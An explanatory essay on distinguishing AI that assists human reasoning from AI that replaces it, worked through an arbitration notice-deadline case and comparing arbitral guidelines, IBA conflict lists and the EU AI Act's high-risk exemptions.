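# Telling AI that assists human reasoning from AI that replaces it, by the structure of the task

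## What it means for AI to assist or to replace a person's reasoning

People now use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly large language models, for work that consists mostly of reasoning, such as deciding claims, auditing products, writing software and learning to prove theorems. Sometimes the AI helps a person think a question through, and sometimes it does the thinking and the person passes the result on. Teachers, employers, arbitration bodies and AI developers have reasons to tell these uses apart, and have tried to do so by the kind of task, the stage a decision has reached, who answers first and how much effort the person makes. For example, the American Arbitration Association advises arbitrators to ensure that AI supports human judgement and never replaces it, according to AAA-ICDR's *Should AI Be Unleashed or Restrained in Arbitration?* Few people would object to that advice, but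 it is harder to apply to a particular case.

### A 90-day deadline

Suppose a care home believes that a public health authority owes it back pay. Their agreement requires the home to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days of the event that caused it, or of learning about that event. The authority refuses to pay on 27 August 2021. After a meeting, it refuses again on 3 November and treats that refusal as final. The home gives notice on 10 January 2022. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker chosen by both sides, must decide whether the notice came in time.

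The clause and the two refusals come from a real dispute. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in that dispute because of the arbitrator's use of AI. The January date is invented. The real notice came nearly three years after the authority's refusals, which was too late whichever refusal the time limit ran from.

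The arbitrator's work has six steps. In the task graph below, an arrow means that the later step uses the earlier step's answer and everything the earlier step received.

```
     1. Find the dated documents
                 |
                 v
        2. Put them in order
                 |
                 v
       3. Frame the questions
            /          \
           v            v
 4. Which event      5. Is the deadline
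    started the         clause valid?
    90 days?
           \            /
            v          v
   6. Conclude and write reasons
```

Informed people can disagree about steps 4 and 5. If the 90 days started with the August refusal, they ended on 25 November and the notice was late. If they started with the November refusal, the home had until 1 February. Lawyers might also disagree about whether the 90-day clause is valid. Quebec law forbids parties to agree on a limitation period other than the statutory one, which is three years for a breach of contract. One lawyer might call the clause a shortened limitation period and therefore void. Another might call it a condition the home must meet before it has any right to sue, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract on that basis. In the real litigation, one side cited another arbitrator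 who had reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

Most of the deciding happens in steps 4 and 5, before the apparent decision in step 6. The deadline defeats the claim only if the clause is valid and the clock started in August. Once somebody has settled those two questions, the outcome follows mechanically, though somebody still has to write the reasons.

Three ways of dividing the work between the arbitrator and an AI system might look like this:

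| Step | Clearly assistive | Clearly substitutive | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the documents | AI | AI | AI |
| 2. Put them in order | AI; person checks the dates | AI | AI; person checks the dates |
| 3. Frame the questions | Person | AI | AI proposes, person edits |
| 4. Choose the starting event | Person | AI | AI recommends an answer with arguments; person reads them and agrees |
| 5. Decide whether the clause is valid | Person, using authorities that the AI found | AI | AI recommends an answer with arguments; person reads them and agrees |
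| 6. Conclude and write reasons | Person | AI; person signs | Person |

A defender of the disputed version can say that the arbitrator read the arguments, was free to reject them and wrote the reasons personally. A critic can reply that the AI supplied both answers that the outcome depends on, and that the arbitrator saw them before forming their own.

Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) distinguishes three requests an arbitrator might make to an AI. It treats asking for authorities on limitation clauses as close to ordinary legal research. Asking for arguments against the arbitrator's tentative reading may also count as assistance, if the arbitrator assesses those arguments independently. The firm sees more difficulty in asking which party has the stronger argument, because the AI is then being asked to weigh the two cases and reach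 a conclusion.

### Assistance, substitution, offloading and oversight

AI use is assistive when the AI helps a person carry out reasoning that remains the person's own. It is substitutive when the AI supplies a judgement or inference that the person was meant to make. Which judgements a person was meant to make depends on why they are doing the task, so nobody can determine this from a task graph.

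Cognitive offloading is a broader and older idea. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, to reduce mental demand. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, add counting on the fingers and writing a note. An arbitrator is offloading whether they have AI sort the letters or rule on the clause, so the term does not distinguish assistive from substitutive use.

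Scalable oversight is a problem in AI safety research that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe as supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Supervision means giving a model reliable labels, rewards or critiques, and it has to keep working after models reach roughly human-level performance. Proposed methods include debate between AI systems in front of a human judge, and amplification, which gives the supervisor AI help with parts of the question. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They also find no documented case of a leading AI developer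 using these methods in production.

### Three reasons for wanting the distinction

One reason is to preserve a person's skill. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, argue that AI that removes effort erodes the capacities education exists to build. They prefer systems that prompt recall, ask questions and withhold the answer. Their evidence is modest. In an exploratory reading of 49 essays by International Baccalaureate students, they found that students reported in 80% of the essays that relying on AI reduces thinking. This is evidence of what students believe, but it gives little indication of the effect's size.

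*Cognitive Debt* (2026) offers a more exact criterion for the same concern, calling an interaction with AI complementary if it increases the person's ability to do the task unaided. A teacher could in principle test for that. But the criterion doesn't clearly cover use that leaves skill unchanged. For example, an arbitrator who has built a thousand chronologies learns nothing when AI builds the next one, and probably loses very little skill.

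Another reason is that only a particular person has the authority to make some decisions, even if others could make them well. In the real dispute, the parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten names, and the Quebec Superior Court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that arbitrator to render the decision. Even an AI system that got every deadline right would not be the decision-maker they chose. Parties can agree to a different arrangement, however. Aceris Law describes a procedure the American Arbitration Association now offers, open only to parties who opt in, in which AI drafts an award and a human arbitrator reviews it and may rewrite it.

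People also want the distinction so that human checking of AI stays effective. Bodkin and colleagues, writing about software and research inside AI companies, hold that approving AI-written output is meaningless if the approver doesn't understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work. An AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

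A person can check work effectively without being able to do it alone. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while talking to an unreliable AI assistant. Together they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than the same people without help. The experiment was small, with results from four participants on each of two sets of 100 questions, and its models are now old. But it suggests that a supervisor can rely heavily on AI and still catch some of its errors. A teacher would care instead about whether the participants became any better at answering the questions themselves.

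Because the reasons differ, the same use of AI can be acceptable on one ground and not on another. If a trainee uses AI for the disputed version of the deadline case as a practice file, no party is bound by the answer, so authority is not in question, but the trainee has skipped the two steps that the exercise was for. An afternoon of help with the same file won't erode a veteran arbitrator's skill, but the parties may fairly complain that something other than their arbitrator answered the two questions that mattered. In a claims office where both sides have agreed that AI will propose the outcome and an employee will review it, the AI's role is authorized, but the employee might not notice if the AI had counted from the wrong refusal.

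Even the clearly assistive version does not assist everyone. When AI does steps 1 and 2, a paralegal whose job is to learn how to build a chronology from a box of letters loses that practice, although no party to the arbitration would object.

Some definitions combine several reasons into one. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a workshop whitepaper, says that AI augments work when the redesigned workflow creates lasting net value, preserves human control, provides for accountability and recovery from errors, and sustains routes for learning. An organisation might well want all of these, but under this definition a workflow that fails only on learning gets the same verdict as one that fails on everything, and the verdict does not show what to fix.

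### What makes a distinction principled and checkable

A distinction between assistive and substitutive use is principled if it follows from a stated reason and treats like cases alike. A rule might bar AI from step 5 because validity is a "legal" question, but allow it at step 4 because dates are "factual". If the rule's reason is that the parties chose this arbitrator to decide, the rule is not principled, because the answer at either step can change the outcome and may require judgement.

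Arbitrators have long used secretaries, who may review authorities and even prepare first drafts, so a stricter rule for AI needs a reason. Aceris Law's reason is that a secretary is an identifiable person with duties of independence and confidentiality, while an AI system has no equivalent duties. That is a good reason for stricter rules on confidential documents, but a weaker reason to consider a secretary's answer to step 5 any more the arbitrator's own than an AI's.

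A distinction is checkable if a third party can apply it using the available evidence. Aceris Law's test is whether the analysis and decision "remain genuinely those of the arbitrator". The test has a clear rationale, but a losing party who sees only the signed award cannot apply it. Anyone with the logs could apply a rule that limited arbitrators to ten AI queries per case, but the limit would be arbitrary, since an arbitrator can hand over the whole decision in a single query.

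Prior commitment comes closer to meeting both conditions. Suppose the arbitrator must record an answer to steps 4 and 5 before opening the AI's. The AI's answer then cannot have shaped the arbitrator's, and another person can check the order by comparing the times of the two records. The arbitrator could still have written the first answer carelessly or copied it from a different AI system.

### Looking at the task or at the person

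One way to tell whether AI assisted or replaced a person's reasoning is to look at the structure of the task, meaning who did which steps, in what order, and who reviewed the results. Another is to judge the person's attitude or effort by how they treated what the AI produced.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses a structural test in an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI takes part and a person verifies the output, and automated if the AI's output goes into the next AI step without human review. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, has AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report, then checks the draft and presents the findings. Drafting is augmented, while fetching and analysis are automated, because the data scientist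 verifies only the report. In the model, checking the report takes the same effort however many AI steps precede it, so firms have a reason to lengthen the chain, sometimes by including steps that people would do better.

In the deadline case, this test would classify steps 4 and 5 of the disputed version as augmented, provided that reading the AI's recommendations counts as verifying them. That classification is sensible for a firm that wants to minimise cost, but it does not address the parties' complaint, because verifying an answer is different from reaching one. An augmented step can therefore be substitutive rather than assistive.

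Anthropic (2026) applies a similar test to records of conversations with Claude, sorting them into five interaction types for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the model. In the January 2026 edition, it counted just over half of the conversations on its consumer site as augmentation, meaning that the user learns, gets feedback or works on a task over several rounds. Most of the traffic that arrived through software was automated use. If an arbitrator had the AI rewrite its ruling on the clause three times, the conversation could count as augmentation, regardless of who did the legal reasoning.

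Reserving a judgement for a person does not ensure that the person thinks it through. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding failures in AI shopping assistants and labels each activity as automated, augmented or reserved to humans. AI agents suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while human auditors had the final say over what counted as a failure and what went into the report. Among 71 auditors, AI help raised the average rate of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2% and widened the range of attacks they tried. But the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and drafts with little change. Some of those drafts may have needed little change, and the division of labour alone does not show whether the auditors thought before agreeing.

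That gap is a reason to look at the person. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes "cognitive surrender", in which someone adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from offloading, which they treat as a strategic choice to hand over a discrete task, as with a calculator. Two arbitrators could follow the disputed version exactly and leave identical files, even if one surrendered and the other tested every argument. Shaw and Nave could infer surrender because they controlled whether the AI was right. Participants with AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when the AI was correct, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. That method wouldn't work in a real arbitration, where nobody can plant errors to see whether the arbitrator catches them.

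In the opinion article *Outsourcing cognition*, Jose, Joseph and colleagues (2025) also focus on the person, sorting offloading into assistive, substitutive and disruptive kinds by its effects on memory, attention, self-monitoring and autonomy. They conclude that what matters is how aware people are of offloading and how much of it they do. This approach fits the concern with skill well enough, but some of those effects take months or years to build up, so a rule for a hearing tomorrow cannot depend on observing them first.

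When judging whether AI assists or replaces a person's skill, though, ignoring the person can lead to plain mistakes. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) examines students who used a chatbot while learning to write proofs. Students who used it more tended to score lower on exams, which could have several causes. One student, who usually solved the main homework problems before turning to the chatbot, recalled asking it about a bonus problem from a previous week that had not made sense. In a log, that request could look the same as one from a classmate who had attempted nothing. A student may also learn from an AI-written proof step by working out why it follows and continuing the proof.

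Effort to understand an AI's answer matters less when authority is at stake. An arbitrator who spends a whole evening coming to understand the answer has still started from it, and the parties may object to that. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without AI, and work on it would stop if they could not. An examiner could likewise ask the arbitrator why the clock started on 3 November and not on 27 August. A good answer would be evidence that the arbitrator understands the ruling now, but it would not show whether the arbitrator or the AI reached it first.

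## Sorting tasks into green, orange and red lists

Nobody can observe an arbitrator's reasoning, but an arbitration body can publish a list of tasks in advance and mark the use of AI for each as allowed, allowed on conditions or barred. Arbitrators would then know the limits before using AI, and a losing party who learned what the arbitrator had used it for could check whether that was allowed. *From algorithms to awards* (Stefer and Fricke, 2025), published in *Arbitration International*, sets out such a list in green, orange and red, colours that arbitrators already knew from the rules on their own conflicts of interest.

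### How the colours work for conflicts of interest

The International Bar Association (IBA) adopted its Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration in 2004 and revised them in 2014 and 2024. Their lists sort an arbitrator's relationships and interests, not tasks. A typical entry concerns an arbitrator who owns shares in one of the parties or used to work with its lawyer. The current version, IBA (2024), divides the red list in two, making four lists in all.

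| List | Examples | What the arbitrator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | Is a director of a party; has a significant financial interest in the outcome | Decline or resign, even if the parties consent |
| Waivable red | Gave a party legal advice on this dispute; works at the same law firm as a party's counsel | Serve only if everyone involved knows of the conflict and all parties expressly agree |
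| Orange | Was a party's counsel in an unrelated matter in the past three years; is a close friend, or an enemy, of a party's counsel | Disclose; silence for 30 days counts as acceptance |
| Green | Once published a general opinion on a legal issue in the case; belongs to the same professional association as counsel | Nothing |

The parties cannot waive the non-waivable entries, even by consent, because these entries rest on the principle that nobody can be their own judge. An orange disclosure is much less serious. An arbitrator who makes one still claims to be impartial, and may stay on despite a party's objection if the authority that hears the challenge finds no conflict.

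Two general standards explain the entries. A conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would think that something other than the merits was likely to influence the arbitrator. The duty to disclose has a lower threshold and covers anything that might raise doubts in the eyes of the parties. The colour of a shareholding, for example, depends on how likely it is to sway the arbitrator's decision. A trivial holding in a publicly listed party is green, a material one is orange, and shares in a privately held party are waivable red. A financially significant interest in a party is non-waivable red.

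The IBA concedes that the borderline between lists "can be thin" and that people can debate where a situation belongs. But the general standards override the lists, so an arbitrator whose situation isn't on any list can still work out what to do.

AI use does not fit this scheme well. Rodríguez (2026) points out in *Where is the Line?* that a conflict of interest must affect impartiality or independence, and that using AI does not obviously affect either. An arbitrator who lets AI decide a case may have no connection with anyone involved. Rodríguez therefore treats misuse of AI as a separate ground for removing an arbitrator or annulling an award, alongside incapacity, undue delay and breach of the parties' agreed procedure.

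### What the IBA has issued on AI

The IBA does not appear to have published a coloured list of AI tasks. The August issue of its *Arbitration Committee Newsletter* (2026) mentions a report on third-party participation in investment cases and a task force on arbitrators' nationality, but no guideline on AI.

A mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement and decides nothing for them. The *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025), issued by the Mediation Committee of the International Bar Association (IBA), have three parts: suggested uses for mediators, parties and institutions; risks and ways of managing them; and a sample statement for disclosing past or planned use of AI. The guidelines make every suggested use subject to the safeguards in the second part, rather than sorting uses into permitted and forbidden.

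*AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a mediator's column on the Canadian legal site Slaw, takes those guidelines as a starting point for a table that grades 11 uses of AI from low to high risk. The column says the table is not a fixed taxonomy. Role-play for training is low risk, and summarising anonymised briefs is moderate. Drafting settlement terms is high risk, because the text creates or releases rights and has to match what the parties agreed. Stefer and Fricke put a first draft of an arbitration award on their green list. The two tasks look alike, but a settlement draft can change a bargain that belongs to the parties, whereas an award draft still has to go through the arbitrator who is responsible for it.

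The Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) hardly sorts tasks. Under the guide, AI may organise and summarise the parties' materials and highlight possible issues, but mediators should treat anything it produces about a party's motives, credibility or legal position as something to explore, not as a conclusion. Whether a mediator is following the guide can therefore depend on how they treat the AI's output, not only on the task they gave it.

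### Stefer and Fricke's lists

Stefer and Fricke's green list contains tasks for which arbitrators can generally use AI without asking the parties. It covers scheduling and other case management, legal research, transcripts, document review, a first draft of the award, and help with deliberations in a three-person tribunal, where AI might suggest compromises.

Orange uses need the parties' agreement, which they can give directly or by adopting arbitration rules that allow the use. These uses are selecting arbitrators, evaluating evidence, proposing settlements (where local law lets arbitrators do so), assisting in legal decision-making, and checking the arbitrator's own award for weaknesses. This requirement is closer to the IBA's waivable red list than to its orange list, which is less strict because an arbitrator discloses and may continue if nobody objects.

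The red list has seven entries, which Stefer and Fricke say arbitrators cannot use "as of now":

- having AI decide the factual or legal issues
- having AI draft legal reasoning without human review, including where its output gives too little explanation for anyone to review it
- basing the award on AI results that go beyond what the parties argued, without letting them comment
- using AI where the law of the seat (the arbitration's legal home) or of the place of enforcement requires arbitrators to be natural persons
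- relying on AI whose data is incomplete or potentially biased
- entering confidential information into software that passes data to third parties
- using AI to judge whether witnesses are credible

### What the colours depend on

Only two red entries, deciding the issues and judging witnesses, are tasks with no conditions attached. The others depend on whether a human reviewed the output, whether the parties could comment, where the arbitration took place, what data the system used and where the information went. An arbitrator could comply with several of them by changing software or emailing the parties, without changing the work the AI does.

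The entries make more sense as warnings about what could undo an award. Stefer and Fricke start from the arbitrator's discretion to run the proceedings, then look for its limits. Arbitrators must decide personally because the parties gave the mandate to them and not to an algorithm. The parties can widen or narrow what arbitrators may do, but the mandatory law of the seat overrides any agreement. Arbitrators also owe a duty of confidentiality. Green uses breach none of these limits, at least in principle. Orange uses come close enough to the mandate to require consent, and red uses give the losing party grounds to challenge the award.

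An arbitrator needs consent to have AI criticise a finished award, but not to have it write an initial draft. AI that criticises an award may suggest changes to its substance. Stefer and Fricke use "initial draft" to mean parts of the award written from information that the arbitrators supply, such as the procedural history, the statement of facts, summaries of testimony, and an allocation of costs that follows from a decision the arbitrators have already made. This drafting is on the green list because the arbitrators make the decisions themselves. The green entry does not cover asking AI for a first draft of the whole award, including its conclusions.

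The parties' consent may resolve some red entries but not others. The parties can accept the risk of putting confidential material into a particular system, perhaps by express agreement, as Stefer and Fricke suggest. But consent may not protect an award if the arbitrator relied on an AI lie detector, because many jurisdictions forbid lie detectors in court and could treat their use as contrary to public policy. The IBA split its red list into waivable and non-waivable entries. Stefer and Fricke did not split theirs, so an arbitrator who reads only their list cannot tell which problems the parties can waive.

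Read literally, two of the red entries would also make almost every use of AI red. Ilhão Moreira and Zhang (2025), in *ChatGPT as a fourth arbitrator?*, published in the same issue of the journal, note that most jurisdictions are generally understood to require arbitrators to be natural persons. If AI is red wherever that requirement applies, even using it to schedule a hearing is red in most jurisdictions. Stefer and Fricke's own discussion covers only awards that AI has in effect rendered. The entry on incomplete or potentially biased data is also too broad, since almost any model's training data might be biased in some respect. Arbitrators therefore need to read the article to use the list safely.

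The green list needs similar care. Stefer and Fricke advise arbitrators to get both parties' consent before entering confidential information into an AI system, and arbitration documents are usually confidential. They also advise arbitrators to disclose, at the very least, that they intend to use AI to draft the award. So although document review and drafting are green tasks, an arbitrator who follows this advice would ordinarily still have to write to the parties before using AI for them.

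### The 90-day deadline on the lists

Ilhão Moreira and Zhang also sort AI uses into three groups, but by a single stated rule, the effect a task can have on the outcome. Arbitrators must handle core tasks without a language model, even if the parties would agree to its use. Core tasks include analysing crucial evidence, determining disputed facts and answering the pivotal legal questions. Tasks that might shape how the arbitrator sees the facts or the law, such as legal research and reviewing the parties' claims, require disclosure and consent. The main task arbitrators may hand over freely is copyediting.

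The table below applies both schemes to the six steps of the care home case. Neither article discusses this case, so some placements are judgement calls.

| What the AI does | Stefer and Fricke | Ilhão Moreira and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches the file for dated documents | Green | Needs consent |
| 2. Puts the documents in order | Green | Needs consent |
| 3. Proposes the questions to answer | No clear entry | Probably needs consent |
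| 4. Recommends which refusal started the 90 days | Orange | Barred |
| 5. Recommends whether the clause is valid | Orange | Barred |
| 6. Drafts reasons from the arbitrator's outline | Green | Probably needs consent |

The two schemes disagree on every step that both clearly classify. Ilhão Moreira and Zhang are stricter throughout, and their rule gives a reason to worry about the early steps. If the AI search missed the letter of 27 August, the arbitrator would see only the November refusal, and a late notice would look timely. This risk seems a better reason to check the search than to ask the parties' permission to run it.

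Step 3 does not fit clearly on any of Stefer and Fricke's lists. They class aids to deliberation in a three-person tribunal as green, and discuss AI that builds decision trees and flags uncertain points as one such aid. They also give the example of AI offering a tribunal several readings of an ambiguous contract clause. A sole arbitrator who asked for readings of the notice clause would have nobody to deliberate with, so the nearest entry would be assistance in legal decision-making, which is orange. There seems to be little reason for the same request to need more permission when one person makes it than when three do, although two colleagues are a safeguard against one arbitrator adopting whatever the AI suggests.

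In the disputed version of the case, the arbitrator reads the AI's recommendations on steps 4 and 5 and agrees. Stefer and Fricke's lists would allow this if the parties had consented. Without consent, it would violate the orange list's terms. Yet the arbitrator's reasoning could be identical in both cases, with the same prompts, the same ten minutes of reading and the same award. Whether the orange list allows a use therefore depends on consent, not on whether the AI assisted or replaced the arbitrator's reasoning.

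Other changes to the facts can also change a task's colour. If the arbitrator uploads the letters to a public chatbot that shares data with other companies, even the document search becomes red, although the AI has made no judgement. If the AI instead suggests that the 90 days ran from the meeting between the two refusals, a date that neither side had argued for, the arbitrator must let the parties comment before relying on it. This protects the parties' right to be heard, but it would apply equally if the arbitrator had thought of the date without AI.

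The most important boundary for substitution separates the orange entry on assisting in legal decision-making from the red one on deciding the issues. Stefer and Fricke place it at human review, which requires arbitrators to check the AI's work, change it where necessary and make the final substantive decision themselves. They do not set a minimum amount of checking, and it would be hard to set one. They also acknowledge that an AI's draft decision can influence arbitrators even when they know it has missed recent cases. An arbitrator can therefore review a recommendation in good faith and still reach a conclusion because the AI recommended it.

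### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

Several bodies have tried to mark the same boundary with examples. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a non-profit foundation that deals with technology disputes, circulated a draft of its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* (2023) for comment before publishing the final version in April 2024. For each guideline, the draft gives examples of uses that comply and uses that do not. Under the rule against delegating decisions, arbitrators may have AI write a first draft of the procedural history or a timeline of key facts, if they check it against the sources. They may not put an AI assessment of the evidence in the decision without doing their own analysis.

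Few arbitrators would dispute either example, but the acceptable use is both clerical and checked, while the unacceptable one is both evaluative and unchecked. The draft's commentary is permissive about the difficult case, an evaluation that the arbitrator has checked. It allows AI to help analyse the arguments, provided that the decision reflects the arbitrator's "personal and independent analysis". In another example, an arbitrator has AI score the persuasiveness of each side's submissions and confirms that the output is accurate. SVAMC objects only that the arbitrator did not disclose this. In the deadline case, the arbitrator could apparently have AI score the arguments on the clause if the parties knew about it and the arbitrator then analysed the arguments independently.

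The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body, says that using AI to search the parties' documents for evidence on an issue carries a "likely far lower" risk than using it to decide the issue, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Arbitrators who use AI warned against "cognitive inertia"*. That fits the difference between step 1 and steps 4 and 5. Baker McKenzie's *The CIArb sets a robust standard for the use of AI* explains that, under Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025), arbitrators may use AI to improve their decision-making but must not delegate decisions to it, and should verify its output independently. But they should also raise the subject with the parties at the start and refrain from using AI if the parties disagree, so one objection from the care home could keep AI out of the chronology as well as the ruling.

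Rodríguez comes closest to identifying what separates a permitted draft from a forbidden one. In one case from the article, an arbitrator relies on AI to decide the dispute. The award contains no errors and the whole tribunal signs it. Rodríguez still considers the arbitrator open to disqualification, because the parties entrusted the decision to the arbitrator. Disclosing the delegation would not cure the breach, and neither would the fact that the arbitrator might have reached the same result alone.

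Rodríguez then varies the case so that the arbitrator decides independently, outlines the decision and has AI write a first draft from that outline under supervision. Rodríguez sees no breach of the mandate and no need for disclosure here, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. AI writes the text of the award in both cases, and the finished awards could be identical, but in the permitted case the arbitrator decided before the AI began to write.

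This structural test treats steps 4 and 5 alike, whether they are called factual or legal. It also gives a reason for Stefer and Fricke's green entry on drafting that does not depend on consent or confidentiality. How well it works depends on the outline. An arbitrator might write, "The clause is valid because it sets a condition for claiming and does not shorten the limitation period. The clock started on 27 August because that refusal was clear. The claim fails." An AI that turned this into ten pages would mostly be writing up the arbitrator's reasoning. If the outline said only "Clause valid, notice late," the AI would have to find the reasons, and the arbitrator might first learn from the draft why the clause was valid. The arbitrator would still have decided first, but the AI would have done most of the legal reasoning.

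In the disputed version, which falls between Rodríguez's two cases, the arbitrator neither signs whatever the AI produces nor decides independently before seeing it. The award is at risk if "relies on AI to decide" includes forming a view with the AI's answer already on the screen, but not if it means only adopting an answer without thought. Rodríguez says the line needs case-by-case analysis for non-decisional and mechanical tasks and asks arbitration institutions for clearer guidance. But the deadline case suggests that guidance is needed at least as much for recommendations on the issues that decide the outcome.

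A product that appeared after Stefer and Fricke's article shows how much the sorting depends on how a task is described. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025) reports that its makers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and advertise it as able to assess claims and generate recommendations. The firm describes it as a way for human arbitrators to prepare awards faster. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes it as the first product that a major arbitral institution has introduced to decide outcomes.

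Under the first description, it assists in legal decision-making and is orange, so the parties' opt-in consent would be enough. Under the second, it decides the issues and is red. Ilhão Moreira and Zhang would presumably reject it under either description, since they reserve the core questions for the arbitrator even when the parties agree otherwise. Which description is right should depend on how much the arbitrator reconsiders before signing, which could differ from case to case.

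### Whether the lists came too soon

A sceptic can object that the AI lists copy the form of the IBA's conflict lists without the experience behind them. A working group of 19 experts prepared the IBA's first version, and the lists rest on statutes, case law and practice from a range of jurisdictions. The IBA revisits the guidelines about every ten years, and more than 60 people worked on the 2024 revision after a survey of practitioners. SVAMC released its draft less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, which did much to make the subject urgent. Stefer and Fricke acknowledge that some applications they sort were not yet on the market, and Ilhão Moreira and Zhang recommend caution partly because there was no case law.

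Early guidance can still be useful because arbitrators are deciding cases now. Anyone revising these lists will have more to work with than the people who first wrote them, since court cases about AI in arbitration have begun to appear. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* lists the Quebec judgment that set aside an award over the arbitrator's use of AI, and *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in a US federal court. Bell (2025), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, has named fabrication and delegation as misuses of generative AI that could threaten the legitimacy of awards.

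A handful of cases provides much less evidence than decades of practice, and the cases may not be representative. Disputes about AI reach a court when someone notices a problem, and an invented citation is much easier to notice than a recommendation that the arbitrator accepted too readily. This is less of a problem for the conflict lists, because a share register or a record of past appointments can reveal a conflict years later, even if the arbitrator did not disclose it. Ilhão Moreira and Zhang concede that it is currently difficult to verify whether arbitrators use language models in accepted ways, and that the parties depend on the arbitrators' honesty. Courts may therefore decide many cases about careless arbitrators but learn very little about those who read the AI's answer first and then wrote an award without obvious errors.

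## How statutes and courts separate preparing a decision from making it

The task lists bind arbitrators only if the parties or their rules adopt them, but legislators and judges have made similar distinctions that carry legal force. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for AI systems that help judges and arbitrators interpret facts and law, but exempts systems that only do preparatory or procedural work. Under EU data protection law, the Union's highest court looks at how heavily the final decision-maker relies on an automated result. Courts that review arbitral awards have faced the same problem with human assistants, and a Quebec judge faced it with AI in 2026.

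### Four exemptions in the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, migration and justice, that make a system "high-risk". A company may sell a high-risk system, but it must assess and reduce the risks, make sure the system performs accurately and provide for human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system with one of the listed uses if the company intends it for any of four kinds of task, on the theory that these tasks do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

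A *narrow procedural task* rearranges information without evaluating it. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for would qualify. Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates would too, unless the software also ranked the documents, labelled some as less useful or suggested what the official should do next.

A system may also *improve the result of a completed human activity*, for example by proofreading a judgment a judge has already written. The Commission points out that the legislature chose the word "improve", not "review". A system that checks someone's decision and offers a substantially different one is therefore not exempt.

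Another exemption covers systems that detect patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier ones. The standard example is AI that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The teacher must have finished grading, and the AI may only compare the grades with earlier ones and explain the discrepancies. It may not work out its own criteria from past grades and propose a new grade. A grade may be changed only after a proper human review.

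Finally, a *preparatory task* comes before an assessment and has very little effect on it. Indexing and searching are typical examples. In a benefits office, giving an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance would be preparatory, because that information is general. If the AI recommended what to do about a particular applicant, its work would no longer be preparatory.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling. The exemption for detecting deviations would not cover AI that looked for odd patterns in a company's hiring decisions if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics. AI that judged whether the care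 home's manager was a reliable witness would presumably be profiling too.

The exemptions for improving finished work and for detecting deviations both require a person to complete an assessment before the AI starts. This resembles prior commitment, although the conditions don't require a record of the person's answer. But AI that starts after the assessment can still influence the decision. The Commission would exempt AI that compares a judge's draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft has not addressed, provided that it doesn't suggest answers or otherwise materially influence the judge's findings. Suppose that an arbitrator's draft in the deadline case ignored the November refusal and the AI pointed this out. This might lead the arbitrator to change the outcome and decide that the notice was in time, even though the AI suggested no answer.

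Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from high-risk status under the AI Act. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, although it may help to show that the task is procedural or preparatory. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company cannot use that oversight to avoid high-risk status. Stefer and Fricke's lists, by contrast, use human review to distinguish assisting an arbitrator from deciding for one.

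### AI for judges and arbitrators

The justice entry in Annex III covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers AI that does the same for out-of-court dispute resolution bodies, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Arbitration generally qualifies because awards are binding, but mediation usually does not because the parties settle voluntarily.

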